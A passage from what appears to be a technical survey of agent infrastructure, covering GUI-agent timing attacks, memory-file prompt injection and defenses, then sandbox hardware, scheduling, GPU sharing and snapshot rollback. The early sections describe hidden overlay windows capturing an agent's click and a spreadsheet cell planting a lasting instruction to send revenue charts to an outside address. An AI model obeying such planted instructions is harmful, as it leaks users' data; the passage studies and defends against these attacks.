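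Three of the ten browser agents in that study resisted layout changes because they click on a named element instead of a position on the screen. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. They still failed when a value changed. In one test, the user allowed a ticket purchase of up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was selecting an action.

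The proposed fix records changes to the page while the model works and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. In 14 test cases, each run ten times, it stopped every failure and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the model's prompt that pages may change made no difference. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. Only the browser could close that gap, for instance by rejecting the click if the page has changed. Busy pages also cause needless interruptions, because a refreshed advertisement can look like a relevant change.

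Other programs on a desktop can also interfere with an agent's actions. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click over ten tasks. In one attack, the attacker placed a hidden window over a "Place Order" button after the screenshot. The window received Claude Opus 4.6's click in all 45 trials and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because Qwen clicked slightly lower and missed it. The attacker must already be running code on the same desktop, so using a fresh virtual machine with only the necessary programs would remove most of the opportunity for this attack.

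One defense checks the screen and the list of open windows for changes just before the agent clicks. It caught all 180 attacks that used windows or overlays, in under 0.1 seconds, but almost none of the attacks that put an invisible layer on the web page, because the two screenshots were identical. The page monitor in *Atomicity for Agents* watches for changes in the page's code, which adding such a layer requires, but it can't detect a window from another program. An agent that uses a browser on a shared desktop therefore needs both checks.

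### Memory files and other agents

A tool result can keep causing harm after the task ends. For example, a cell in `sales.xlsx` might lead the agent to save a note that all revenue charts should also go to an outside address. Deleting the spreadsheet or starting a fresh sandbox won't remove the note, and the harness will load it again in the next session.

Anthropic lists several places where such a note could survive, including a product's memory feature, the `CLAUDE.md` files that hold standing instructions for a project, attached folders, and the saved state of scheduled agents. It expects scanning at the start of each session to become more common, but gives no figures for how often these attacks work or how many a scan would catch. Accidental errors persist in the same way, so an agent that misreads a revenue figure in a screenshot and saves it may repeat the mistake for months.

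*AgentKernel*'s source labels would mark the malicious note as untrusted, and a harness could ask the user before saving any standing instruction. Tasks that read files from strangers could run with memory set to read-only, although the agent would then be unable to save anything it learned from those tasks.

Passing results through a second agent can reduce the danger or increase it. An agent without tools, like CaMeL's reading model, could read the untrusted workbook and return only structured facts, such as twelve revenue figures. The harness can check that each one is a number, which cannot contain an instruction to email customers. A free-text field such as "notes" could let such an instruction through, because the reading agent might copy the malicious cell into it.

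Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a reader agent's summary more than a raw tool result because the summary came from one of the system's own agents. An attacker who couldn't manipulate the main agent directly could then do so through the reader. The main agent should trust the summary no more than the reader's least trustworthy input, unless the harness has checked the summary against a strict format.

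## The processors, memory and graphics hardware that tools need

The spreadsheet job runs on two kinds of hardware. The model usually runs on accelerators, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. `chart.py` runs on an ordinary processor, as do shells, compilers, browsers and most other tools. The processor is mostly idle while the model generates text, and the accelerator can serve other users while the script runs.

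Processors and memory can make up a large share of the cost of running a model with tools. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, excluding those that need a GPU. Sandbox processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. This share rises as model prices fall. Among models that score at least 50% on an earlier version of the benchmark, the cheapest released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens and the cheapest released in July 2026 costs $0.11, while the price of renting a processor has hardly changed.

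### How much of the time tools take

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool processing on CPUs took up to 88% of the total time. The study timed five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a much faster GPU.

| Work | Main tool | Tool's share, slower GPU | Tool's share, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | Working out molecules' 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
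| Questions about documents | Searching 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Questions about web pages | Summarising the pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | Shell commands and Python | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Mathematics | An online calculator | At most 12% | At most 23% |

The 88% figure comes from the chemistry agent, and the figure for document search was slightly higher. A faster GPU usually raises the tool's share because it shortens only the model's part of the work. Document search was also slow by design, because it compared each question with every document, while many search systems use a faster approximate method.

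These results don't carry over to every agent. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, and tools took only 2–29% of the time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of the ten applications it measured.

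A tool may also be slow because it is waiting for a remote service. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found that their web-search agents spent 49% of the time waiting for web services and only 10.5% running tools locally, so better processors would help those agents very little.

### Memory and the number of agents on a machine

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents' resource use second by second in *AgentCgroup*. They ran Claude Code 144 times on 111 software tasks, using GLM-4.7-Flash for all 111 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 of them. Each run had its own container without resource limits, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

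Container start-up and tool execution took 55–60% of the time, and the model took the rest. Start-up alone took 31–48%, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB. Preparing containers in advance could avoid much of this delay, so the 55–60% partly reflects how these containers were set up.

Claude Code itself used a steady baseline of about 185 MB of memory. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, the container averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. The peak depends on the command rather than the tool, since the same shell tool runs both `git status` and a large test suite.

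Suppose an operator reserves enough memory for each agent's peak, and the peaks are 2–4 GB. The machine then has room for

128 GB ÷ 4 GB = 32 agents, or 128 GB ÷ 2 GB = 64 agents.

The processor would be mostly idle. With Haiku, an agent used an average of 13.2% of one core, so 64 agents would use about 8.4 of the 24 cores (64 × 0.132), or 35%. Most of the memory would be unused too, because 64 idle copies of Claude Code need only about 12 GB.

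Choi and colleagues point out that Zheng and colleagues estimated these numbers from single runs and never ran 32 or 64 agents together. The numbers also depend heavily on the workload. The next table shows the same division with peaks from other measurements, again leaving no memory for the host.

| Peak memory per sandbox | Where the figure comes from | Sandboxes in 128 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MB | Cheng and colleagues, general tasks | 640 |
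| 800 MB | Chang and colleagues, median | 160 |
| 2–4 GB | Zheng and colleagues, heavier coding tasks | 32–64 |
| 28 GB | Chang and colleagues, highest, during compiling and testing | 4 |

Low average processor use seems to be typical. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them. But the processor or disk can sometimes reach its limit before memory does. When Choi and colleagues sent many requests to one machine, document search used all the processor's capacity at one request per second. One set of programming tasks was limited by the disk even at the lowest request rate, writing about 200 MB per second to a disk with a maximum of 207 MB per second.

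### Why a fixed memory limit works badly

Linux can put a hard limit on a container's memory through its control group. If the container goes over the limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process. For the medical imaging task, a limit at the 4,060 MB peak would leave about 93% of the reserved memory unused on average, but with a limit at the 264 MB average, the task would be killed the first time it ran its tests.

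In this experiment, Claude Code ran in the same container as its tools, so a killed agent could lose its working conversation as well as the command it was running. A restarted agent may then solve the problem a different way and need a different amount of memory. A harness outside the sandbox, such as the one OpenAI runs for its Agents API, would keep running and could send the model a report of what happened.

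The operator could try to base the memory limit on earlier runs, but agents often repeat commands. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Earlier attempts sometimes left up to 502 MB of memory in use, so a limit that was sufficient for the first attempt might be too low for the fifth. Zheng and colleagues also argue that demand varies between runs of the same task, but their evidence is weak. They repeated one task three times, and the 1.8-fold variation they report is in running time, not memory use.

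Their proposed system, also called AgentCgroup, manages memory for each tool call separately:

1. A wrapper around the shell puts every command in its own control group inside the agent's. A test suite can then have a limit that doesn't apply to Claude Code itself.
2. When memory runs short, a small program in the host's kernel slows down low-priority commands that request more, and freezes them if necessary. It runs in the kernel because memory use can grow by 3 GB in a second, and a separate monitoring program might react too late.
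3. The agent can say in advance whether a command needs a lot of memory. If the kernel still has to kill the command, the wrapper returns a message with its peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running only some of the tests.

The early results are promising but limited. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times normal speed, one with high priority and two with low. Together the agents needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB available. Without the new control, the kernel killed one of the low-priority agents. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority agent took 2.8% longer. In a milder test with 1,300 MB available, the control reduced the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

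A recording can't respond to a message, so this experiment didn't test whether agents give useful hints or change their approach after a failure. The prototype also needs changes to Linux that its developers were still reviewing.

A shortage can do harm even if the kernel kills nothing. If an agent is timing versions of a program to make it faster, and other sandboxes take processor time during one of the tests, the agent may reject an improvement or keep a change that did nothing. Li and colleagues ran ten tool calls ten times each with different amounts of processor and memory, and found that smaller amounts made the times longer and less consistent. On AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up code, competition for resources raised some final scores and lowered others. They conclude that it's better to delay such a call than to run it with too little, since the agent can't distinguish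 the delay from a slow model.

### Clock speed, cores and memory speed

A buyer choosing a processor for agents can pay for faster cores or for more of them. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested both in November 2026 on a high-end Intel desktop chip. They recorded an agent's work on 39 Terminal-Bench tasks, then replayed the same model responses and tool calls under different hardware settings. Their times exclude the simulated time for generating the model's responses.

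| Change | Agents running | Speed-up in the median task |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | One | 1.154 times |
| Clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | Eight, one per core | 1.341 times |
| From one core to four | One | At most 1.049 times |
| Memory speed doubled | One | About 1% or less |

Clock speed mattered most, but more than doubling it saved a single agent less than two seconds on a median task of about 12 seconds. A user would notice the difference even less, because they also wait for the model. Extra cores hardly helped, probably because a single agent mostly does one thing at a time. The memory result concerns memory speed, not capacity, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that coding agents run out of memory first.

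Agents can slow each other down even when each has its own core. With eight agents on eight cores, the median task took 13.4 seconds, compared with 11.1 for one agent on one core. The cores still share a cache, which holds recently used data, and the connection to main memory. Letting sandboxes share cores as well seems to slow them further. In a test by Chang and colleagues, eight Codex sandboxes took an average of 54 seconds when each had 16 logical processors to itself and 66 seconds when all eight shared the same 128.

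More cores do help with other kinds of work. Choi and colleagues gave their tools eight cores instead of two, with a new request arriving every two seconds. Document search became up to 13 times faster, programming up to 1.88 times and web search at most 1.04 times. Four times as many cores probably made document search 13 times faster because, with two cores, searches arrived faster than the machine could finish them, so each request also had to wait for earlier ones.

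### From a shell to a full desktop

A shell needs little hardware until it runs something demanding. A browser needs more because it runs each page's scripts and lays out and draws the result. A full desktop adds an operating system, a window manager and office programs. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for running many such desktops at once to train computer-use agents, gives each desktop a disk of about 24 GB and limits its memory to 6 GB.

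| Tool | Main hardware need | A measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Memory for short bursts | About 50 MB at rest and 200 MB at peak for general tasks (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Browser | Processor time and memory for each page | 53% of the agent's time went on browser work when it received only a text outline of the page (Chang and colleagues) |
| Full desktop | Memory and disk space | 6 GB of memory and 24 GB of disk (Qin and colleagues) |
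| 3D graphics | A real or virtual graphics device | DeepSeek runs games and 3D programs in full virtual machines (Huang and colleagues) |
| Code written for a GPU | All or part of a GPU | Over 99% of one research agent's cost was for its sandbox (Chang and colleagues) |

Non-text results also add work for the accelerator that runs the model. When the browser agent received the page's code and a screenshot as well as the text outline, its input grew 4.8-fold and the model's share of the time rose from 46.9% to 61.6%.

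Desktops are slow as well as large. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the desktop accounted for more than 70% of a computer-use agent's time, far more than the quarter to a third that Aggarwal and colleagues' figures suggest. The model's speed may explain part of the difference. When Chang and colleagues ran the agent's model on their own hardware, serving four requests together instead of one raised the time per token from 7 to 30 milliseconds and made the model slower than the desktop.

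### What 128 desktops cost

Qin and colleagues compared ways of renting servers for 128 desktops. At 2025 prices, renting 128 servers with one desktop each cost about $300 a day, and renting two servers with 64 desktops each cost about $30. A desktop on its own small server often overloads the processor, for example when a program opens, and then leaves it idle. Desktops on a large server are mostly busy at different times, so they can share cores. Memory then limits the number of desktops, and in 2025 it was much cheaper to add than processor cores.

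Three of the servers they priced show where the saving comes from.

| Processor cores | Memory | Desktops per server | Cost per desktop per day | Cost per server per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 | About $76 |
| 96 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 | About $100 |
| 88, older model | 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 | About $29 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Between the first two servers, quadrupling the memory raised the daily cost by about a third and made room for 3.6 times as many desktops. The further drop to $0.23 came from renting an older, cheaper machine with the same amount of memory. Qin and colleagues emphasise memory, but cheap old processors contributed a lot to their lowest price. The calculation would change if memory became more expensive relative to processors.

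Disk use would also be high if each desktop had a complete copy of the operating system, since 128 copies at 24 GB each take about 3.1 TB. OSGym stores the common parts once and gives each desktop separate space only for what it changes, which reduced the total to 366 GB.

### Drawing graphics in a virtual machine

An agent that uses a spreadsheet program doesn't need a GPU, because an ordinary processor can draw menus and cells well enough. Games and 3D design programs may run too slowly that way, or refuse to start. DeepSeek's platform gives full virtual machines a virtual graphics device for this purpose. In general, such a device works like this:

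1. A program in the virtual machine asks its graphics library to draw a scene.
2. The driver for the virtual device passes the drawing commands to software on the host.
3. The host's software checks and translates the commands, then has the real GPU carry them out.
4. The finished picture appears on the virtual machine's display, where the harness can take a screenshot.

Some programs use graphics commands that the host doesn't support. Huang and colleagues handle these with translation layers such as DXVK, which converts the commands used by many Windows games into a form that other systems accept.

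Several virtual machines can share one GPU this way without any of them controlling it directly. The weak point is the host's graphics software, which has to process complicated commands from untrusted code. A flaw there could let an attacker escape the virtual machine. Firecracker has no graphics device, so it avoids this risk but can't provide hardware graphics. A desktop that only needs office software is safer without GPU access.

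### Sharing and dividing a GPU

Some tool calls run code written for a GPU, for example to train a small model or time new GPU software. DeepSeek runs short jobs of this kind in containers created in advance. Huang and colleagues describe two modes. In shared mode, several containers share a GPU instance, which suits light jobs whose speed doesn't matter. In exclusive mode, one container has the instance to itself, which an agent needs to measure how fast its code runs.

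DeepSeek uses Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of some Nvidia chips that divides one GPU into several instances, each with its own computing units and share of the memory. One job can then run at full speed on its instance while others use the rest. DeepSeek compiles the code on ordinary processors first so that compilation doesn't occupy an instance. It also keeps Python processes ready with the usual libraries loaded, so the GPU job can start immediately.

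| Arrangement | What different jobs share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instance | Computing units, memory and the driver | One job can slow or crash another, or exploit a driver flaw |
| Exclusive instance on a divided GPU | The physical chip and usually the driver | A flaw in the driver or in the chip's separation |
| Whole GPU for one virtual machine | No GPU hardware at the same time | Data or changes left behind for the next user |

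Containers with GPU access normally send requests to a driver in the kernel they share. This driver is large and complicated, and containers still use it when the GPU is divided between them. The software that connects containers to GPUs can also have flaws. In 2025, Nvidia fixed one in its Container Toolkit that let a malicious container take control of the host.

Huang and colleagues say dividing the GPUs isolates performance, which is a weaker claim than security against an attacker. DeepSeek reuses the containers and makes only a best effort to clean up between jobs, so one job might leave behind something that affects the next. It recommends this type of sandbox for work that needs little isolation. The containers run inside a virtual machine, which helps protect the physical server but doesn't separate containers in the same virtual machine from each other.

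A more cautious way to run GPU code from strangers is to attach a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine and reset the GPU before anyone else uses it. This is expensive, because the customer usually pays for the GPU even while the agent is waiting for the model. The research agent whose sandbox charges made up over 99% of its costs ran scientific experiments in containers with GPUs, where an idle minute costs far more than in a shell.

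## Running many sandboxes at once

A company that trains a model to use tools may need tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, needs its own sandbox, because otherwise the attempts would overwrite each other's files. Many training methods also compare several rollouts of the same task, which multiplies the number of sandboxes needed.

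*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a typical programming rollout at Amazon, which uses two sandboxes. In the first, the agent receives a bug report and works on a copy of the project. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes and applies them in a second, clean sandbox, where tests determine the score. In the sampled runs, the first sandbox spent 74–91% of its lifetime waiting for the model.

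Evaluation works much the same way, except that the scores measure the model instead of changing it. Public services such as chat assistants also need many sandboxes, but their users arrive at different times, so demand probably changes more gradually.

DeepSeek uses its DSec platform for both training and evaluation. According to Huang and colleagues, one unit of it has nearly 160 machines, with a total of 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. It runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and a single job can request 32,000 of them.

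### From request to deletion

DSec offers four types of sandbox, and the training software chooses one for each task.

| Type | Typical use | How DSec runs it |
|---|---|---|
| FnCall | Short jobs that keep no state, such as compiling a program | In a container created in advance, which later jobs reuse |
| Container | Software projects and general tool use | In a new container inside a virtual machine |
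| MicroVM | Security tasks and some computer use | In Firecracker, with its own kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics and other complete systems | In QEMU |

Containers and microVMs account for most of the sandboxes and most of the hardware they use. A request for one goes through these stages:

1. **Authentication.** The request names the sandbox's type, environment, processor and memory limits, network rules and lifetime. An identity service checks who sent it and whether they may create the sandbox.
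2. **Choice of machine.** A placement service rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware. It picks a few of the others at random and chooses the least busy of those.
3. **Local admission.** A program on the chosen machine, called the edge, checks whether there is still room. If not, it refuses, and the placement service tries another machine.
4. **Environment assembly.** The edge attaches the files, applies the network rules and starts the sandbox.
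5. **Execution.** Each command goes to the edge and then to a small program inside the sandbox, which runs it in a shell and returns the output. Files and background processes remain between commands.
6. **Pause.** If the training job loses its GPUs for a while, DSec can pause the sandbox and reclaim its memory.
7. **Deletion.** The job stops the sandbox, or the edge removes it when its time limit expires.

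The random choice in the second stage keeps requests from piling up on one machine. DSec runs several copies of the placement service, and their load data for each machine is always slightly out of date. If every copy chose the machine that looked least busy, a burst of requests would land on the same one.

In a test at Amazon, Yan and colleagues started 1,000 sandboxes on a cluster with 375 eligible machines. The cluster's default scheduler put as many as 65 of them on one machine, and 254 sandboxes failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When Sandman spread them out, no machine received more than three, and none failed. The slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds to start with the default scheduler and at least 8 seconds with Sandman. This was a single pair of runs, but it suggests that a cluster can handle a burst badly even when it has plenty of free processors.

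DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on a separate network from the trusted GPU servers, which run the model and the training software. It does not trust the sandboxes because they run code the model wrote and can sometimes reach the internet. All traffic between the two networks passes through one service, the API server, so DeepSeek has only one path to guard, though this path still carries untrusted output back to the GPU servers. Many copies of the API server share the work. Each sandbox's ID includes the machine it runs on, so any copy can forward a command without looking up the sandbox's location in a shared record.

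Sandboxes can also outlive the jobs that requested them. If a job cancels a request after the cluster has accepted it, the sandbox may still start, and the job will no longer be there to use or delete it. In one stress test at Amazon, 5,904 abandoned sandboxes stayed until a general clean-up at the end. Sandman now keeps managing every accepted request even if the caller cancels. In a test with 300 requests and random cancellations, no sandboxes were left behind. OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The test had extended their lifetime to four hours, and the default of ten minutes would have limited the waste.

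### Average load and peak load

A simple formula, known as Little's law, gives the average number of sandboxes running at once:

average concurrency = arrival rate × mean lifetime.

Three million sandboxes a day is about 35 a second. DeepSeek reports a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes for containers but no mean. With the median in its place, the formula gives

35 per second × 17.4 minutes × 60 seconds per minute ≈ 36,000 sandboxes.

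The reported peak is about 380,000, more than ten times as many.

Part of the gap comes from long-lived sandboxes. One percent of containers last more than three hours, which pulls the mean above the median. If lifetimes follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for durations, with a median of 17.4 minutes and exactly 1% above three hours, the mean is about 29 minutes and average concurrency rises to about 60,000. Reaching 380,000 this way would require a mean of about three hours, which is very unlikely when half of the containers last less than 17.4 minutes.

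Bursts probably explain most of the rest. DSec has created more than 5,000 sandboxes in a second, over 140 times its average rate, and at that speed it could start 380,000 in 76 seconds. Twelve of the largest jobs running together would need 384,000. Long lifetimes make bursts worse because sandboxes from one burst are still running when the next begins. At Amazon, one group of training runs created an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together.

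If all 380,000 sandboxes ran on the unit's own machines, each would average about 0.08 processor cores and 660 MB of memory. This can work only because most sandboxes are waiting for the model at any time.

DSec also sends some new requests to rented virtual machines in a commercial cloud when DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy. It keeps 30 TB of environment files there, enough for 70% of container jobs. In one unit, 200 rented machines handle about 30% of the overflow.

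### Loading environments on demand

Every sandbox in a burst needs its files before it can start work. DeepSeek divides an environment into a base image (such as Linux with Python), a workspace (the task's project and its libraries) and toolkits (the harness and other tools). In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces. If DeepSeek packed each combination into a single image, it would have to rebuild every image containing a toolkit whenever that toolkit changed.

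DSec instead stacks the parts as read-only layers when it creates the sandbox. Linux presents the stack as one folder tree and stores anything the agent writes in a separate layer on top. Many sandboxes can share one copy of a toolkit, and updating the toolkit replaces only its layer.

The layers stay on a shared storage cluster. For containers, each machine keeps a local index of the files and fetches their contents only when a program reads them. This saves a lot of copying, because programs use only a small part of most images. In DeepSeek's sample, for example, programs read only 9.2% of the 12.1 GB of Java images, or about 1.1 GB.

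Huang and colleagues tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines.

| How the machines got the images | Time to finish all tasks | Disk writes per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Already stored locally | About 35 minutes | About 600 GB |
| Fetched on demand | About 35 minutes | About 700 GB |
| Copied in full before starting | Over 60 minutes | Over 1,600 GB |

Copying everything first took 1.71 times as long as fetching on demand. In a separate test, unpacking a compressed archive of the workspace and toolkits in every sandbox took 79 minutes, while attaching them as ready-made layers took 45 minutes.

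These results depend on storage fast enough to serve reads from thousands of machines, which DeepSeek already had for training. Amazon decided against on-demand loading because it would need extra software on every machine, and instead relies on image copies stored on each machine. In Amazon's records, the median sandbox took 4.1 seconds to create when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download it.

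Both choices seem sensible because Amazon and DeepSeek reuse images to very different degrees. A training run at Amazon created an average of about 26,000 sandboxes from 24 to 88 images, so a local copy could serve many sandboxes. At DeepSeek, the median image served only three sandboxes in a job, and a week's images took up more than 130 TB, far more than one machine can store.

### Starting sandboxes before anyone needs them

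Prewarming means starting sandboxes before they are needed. Amazon tried this for the second sandbox in each rollout, which runs the tests. In three pairs of training runs, prewarming reduced the typical wait for this sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But the waiting sandboxes held processors and memory, so the total processor time reserved rose to 2.46 times the original amount.

The effect of prewarming on training speed is unclear. Prewarmed runs reached the 24th training step 9.4% sooner. But in two of the three pairs of runs, most of the difference came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than prewarming could explain. After the first step, prewarmed runs averaged 8.7 seconds less per step (95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds less to 21.0 seconds more).

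Even perfect prewarming could not have saved much training time, since waiting for grading sandboxes took up only 4.5–6.8% of it without prewarming and 1–2% with it. Yan and colleagues estimate that in other runs, sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. If that ratio also held here, reserving 2.46 times as much sandbox capacity would cost an extra 2.5–6% of the GPU bill, roughly what the time saved would be worth.

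The prewarmed sandboxes stayed ready for up to 35 minutes after the last request for their image, but a shorter limit might work better. In simulations with recorded requests, a five-minute limit cut the idle time roughly in half, and about 95–98% of requests were still served immediately. By default, Amazon creates sandboxes only on request.

### Sharing memory and processors

Once thousands of sandboxes are running, memory becomes scarce. MicroVMs waste it in two ways. Each guest kernel caches its own copy of the files it reads, so a machine with 500 microVMs could hold hundreds of copies of the same Python library. A guest also doesn't automatically return memory to the host when it stops using it.

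To avoid duplicating read-only layers, DSec maps the host's copy of a file directly into every microVM that needs it. In a test with real training tasks, this alone reduced peak memory use by 40.2%. To recover unused memory, a monitor in each guest discards file data that no program has touched for some time, and the guest then reports the free memory to the host. This hardly changed the peak but reduced total use over time by 21.2%. Using both gave the lowest memory use, but the two percentages can't be added because they measure different things.

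Sharing files also has drawbacks. Peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%, and each guest needs memory equal to 1/64 of the shared disk's size to keep track of it. A 128 GB disk would take up 2 GB of memory in every microVM. DSec therefore uses the method only for read-only base images and toolkits.

Processor time is easier to share, but some tasks are sensitive to delay. For instance, an agent playing chess may have a fixed time for each move. DSec labels these sandboxes latency-sensitive and the rest best-effort. It applies two rules:

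- Best-effort programs run only when no latency-sensitive program wants the processor.
- A latency-sensitive program doesn't share a core with unrelated best-effort work, because two programs on one core slow each other down.

Huang and colleagues measured how long a chess program took per move while best-effort work used half of the machine's capacity. Without either rule, each move took 45.2% longer than on a machine without the best-effort work. The first rule alone hardly helped, but with both, the increase fell to 17.3%. The remaining delay came mainly from lower clock speeds and from competition for the processor's cache and memory connection.

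All these measurements come from a ten-machine test cluster, though DeepSeek uses the same methods in production. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine.

### How overcommitting can change a score

Competition for resources between sandboxes can distort the scores used to train a model, so that the model learns partly from noise. Li and colleagues took programs that agents had written for 32 AlgoTune tasks and rescored them under different sharing policies. Simple overcommitment raised scores by an average of 77% (standard deviation 278%). When the policy reserved each sandbox's full resources, a repeat run raised them by an average of only 1% (standard deviation 5%).

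Reserving full resources for every sandbox prevents this, but in one of their tests it kept the processors only 23% busy for six hours. Their system, TideSand, controls when each tool call starts:

1. The model's responses pass through a proxy. If a response contains a demanding tool call, the proxy holds it until the machine has enough free capacity.
2. If memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of sandboxes that are waiting for the model to disk, then brings it back before their next tool call.
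3. It saves a few sandboxes before risky calls. If the machine becomes overloaded, it stops some of those calls, restores the saved state and tries again later.

TideSand completed 3.8–10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation. Its AlgoTune scores changed by an average of −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. The overcommitment policy tested admits sandboxes much as DSec does but lacks DSec's processor priorities, so the 77% figure is not a measurement of DSec.

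Other sandbox settings can change a score. Yan and colleagues ran the official solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions, and 15 solutions passed in some and failed in others. Eleven of these differences appeared when the researchers blocked outgoing network access.

### Pausing a rollout

GPU clusters often interrupt a training job to make room for another. A rollout may have run for an hour by then, so DSec keeps its sandbox and frees the memory. It freezes a container's programs and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves the memory and processor state in a snapshot and shuts down the Firecracker process. The next command sent to either kind of sandbox resumes it.

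DeepSeek originally ran the agent's loop on the GPU servers, so an interruption destroyed the loop but not the sandbox. To recover, the training software reused the logged results of earlier commands. It didn't run the commands again because some, such as adding a line to a file, would have taken effect twice. Starting with its V4.1 model, DeepSeek runs the loop on DSec as well, so the whole rollout survives an interruption and the training job reconnects to it.

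Smaller systems do something similar. *InfiX-V1* (2026), by the company InfiX AI, describes a system that gives each task its own microVM. If a rollout is unfinished when the training process is ready to update the model, the system can suspend it, pause its time limit and resume it after the update. This keeps a few slow rollouts from delaying the rest.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot also lets an agent return to an earlier point and try something else. Some methods do this systematically, trying several actions from the same state, scoring the results and continuing from the best. An agent using such a method may save its state after nearly every action, so even one-second snapshots soon add up to a long delay.

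The harness has to restore files and memory together. Suppose an agent loads `sales.xlsx` into a running Python session, deletes some rows and saves the file. If the harness restores only the file, the shortened table is still in Python's memory, and a later save could overwrite the restored file.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, make snapshots fast by recording only what has changed. In their test tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox works like this:

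1. When an action ends and the agent is waiting for the model, DeltaBox makes the current writable file layer read-only and adds an empty one on top.
2. It copies the agent's process and freezes the copy. The two share memory, and Linux duplicates a piece of it only when one of them changes it.
3. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

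DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a sandbox's state, all of it while the agent would be waiting anyway, and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore it. On the same tasks, restoring a whole microVM took 425 milliseconds with E2B and 644 with CubeSandbox, and rerunning all earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 rollouts from one prepared state, in 0.55–5.1 milliseconds each.

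This speed comes with weaker separation. All the branches of a task run in one microVM and share its kernel, so an attempt that crashes the kernel would stop the others too. DeltaBox restores only the files in the task's project folder, so changes elsewhere on the disk may survive a rollback.

Desktops are harder to copy because their state also includes open windows, the clipboard and browser sessions. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole desktop in a container, including the software that draws the screen. It copies a desktop by pausing it briefly, recreating its programs in a new container and letting the two containers share unchanged memory and files. It saves a permanent snapshot in the background. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 for CRIU, a standard Linux tool. Agents that copied their desktops as they worked finished tasks up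 to 1.5 times faster with TClone than with CRIU, and up to 1.9 times faster than with full virtual machines.

A user could let an agent work on a copy of their desktop and keep the result only if it looks right. Merging the copy back into the original is difficult if the user has edited the same files in the meantime, and TClone may then prompt the user to resolve the conflict.

### What rollback can't undo

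Rollback restores the sandbox but not anything outside it. If the agent has emailed the chart to Sam, restoring an earlier snapshot does not recall the message. If the harness also restores the agent's history from before the email, the model's context no longer shows that the chart was sent, so the agent may send it again. Copying a sandbox can also duplicate the email. If 16 copies of a desktop each finish the job, Sam will receive 16 emails.

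Some outside actions, such as downloading a package, are harmless to repeat. For others, Dong and colleagues list three remedies. The outside service can treat several changes as one transaction and cancel them together, the system can hold back outgoing actions until it has chosen a branch, or a later action can compensate for an earlier one, as a refund does for a payment. Holding actions back is the best remedy for email, because the recipient can't unread a message, but it fails when the agent needs a reply to continue.

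TClone closes all connections to outside services when it copies a desktop, because a server can't sensibly treat two copies as the same client. Each copy has to connect again, and the harness can then restrict that copy's network access or require approval.

### Clusters of desktops

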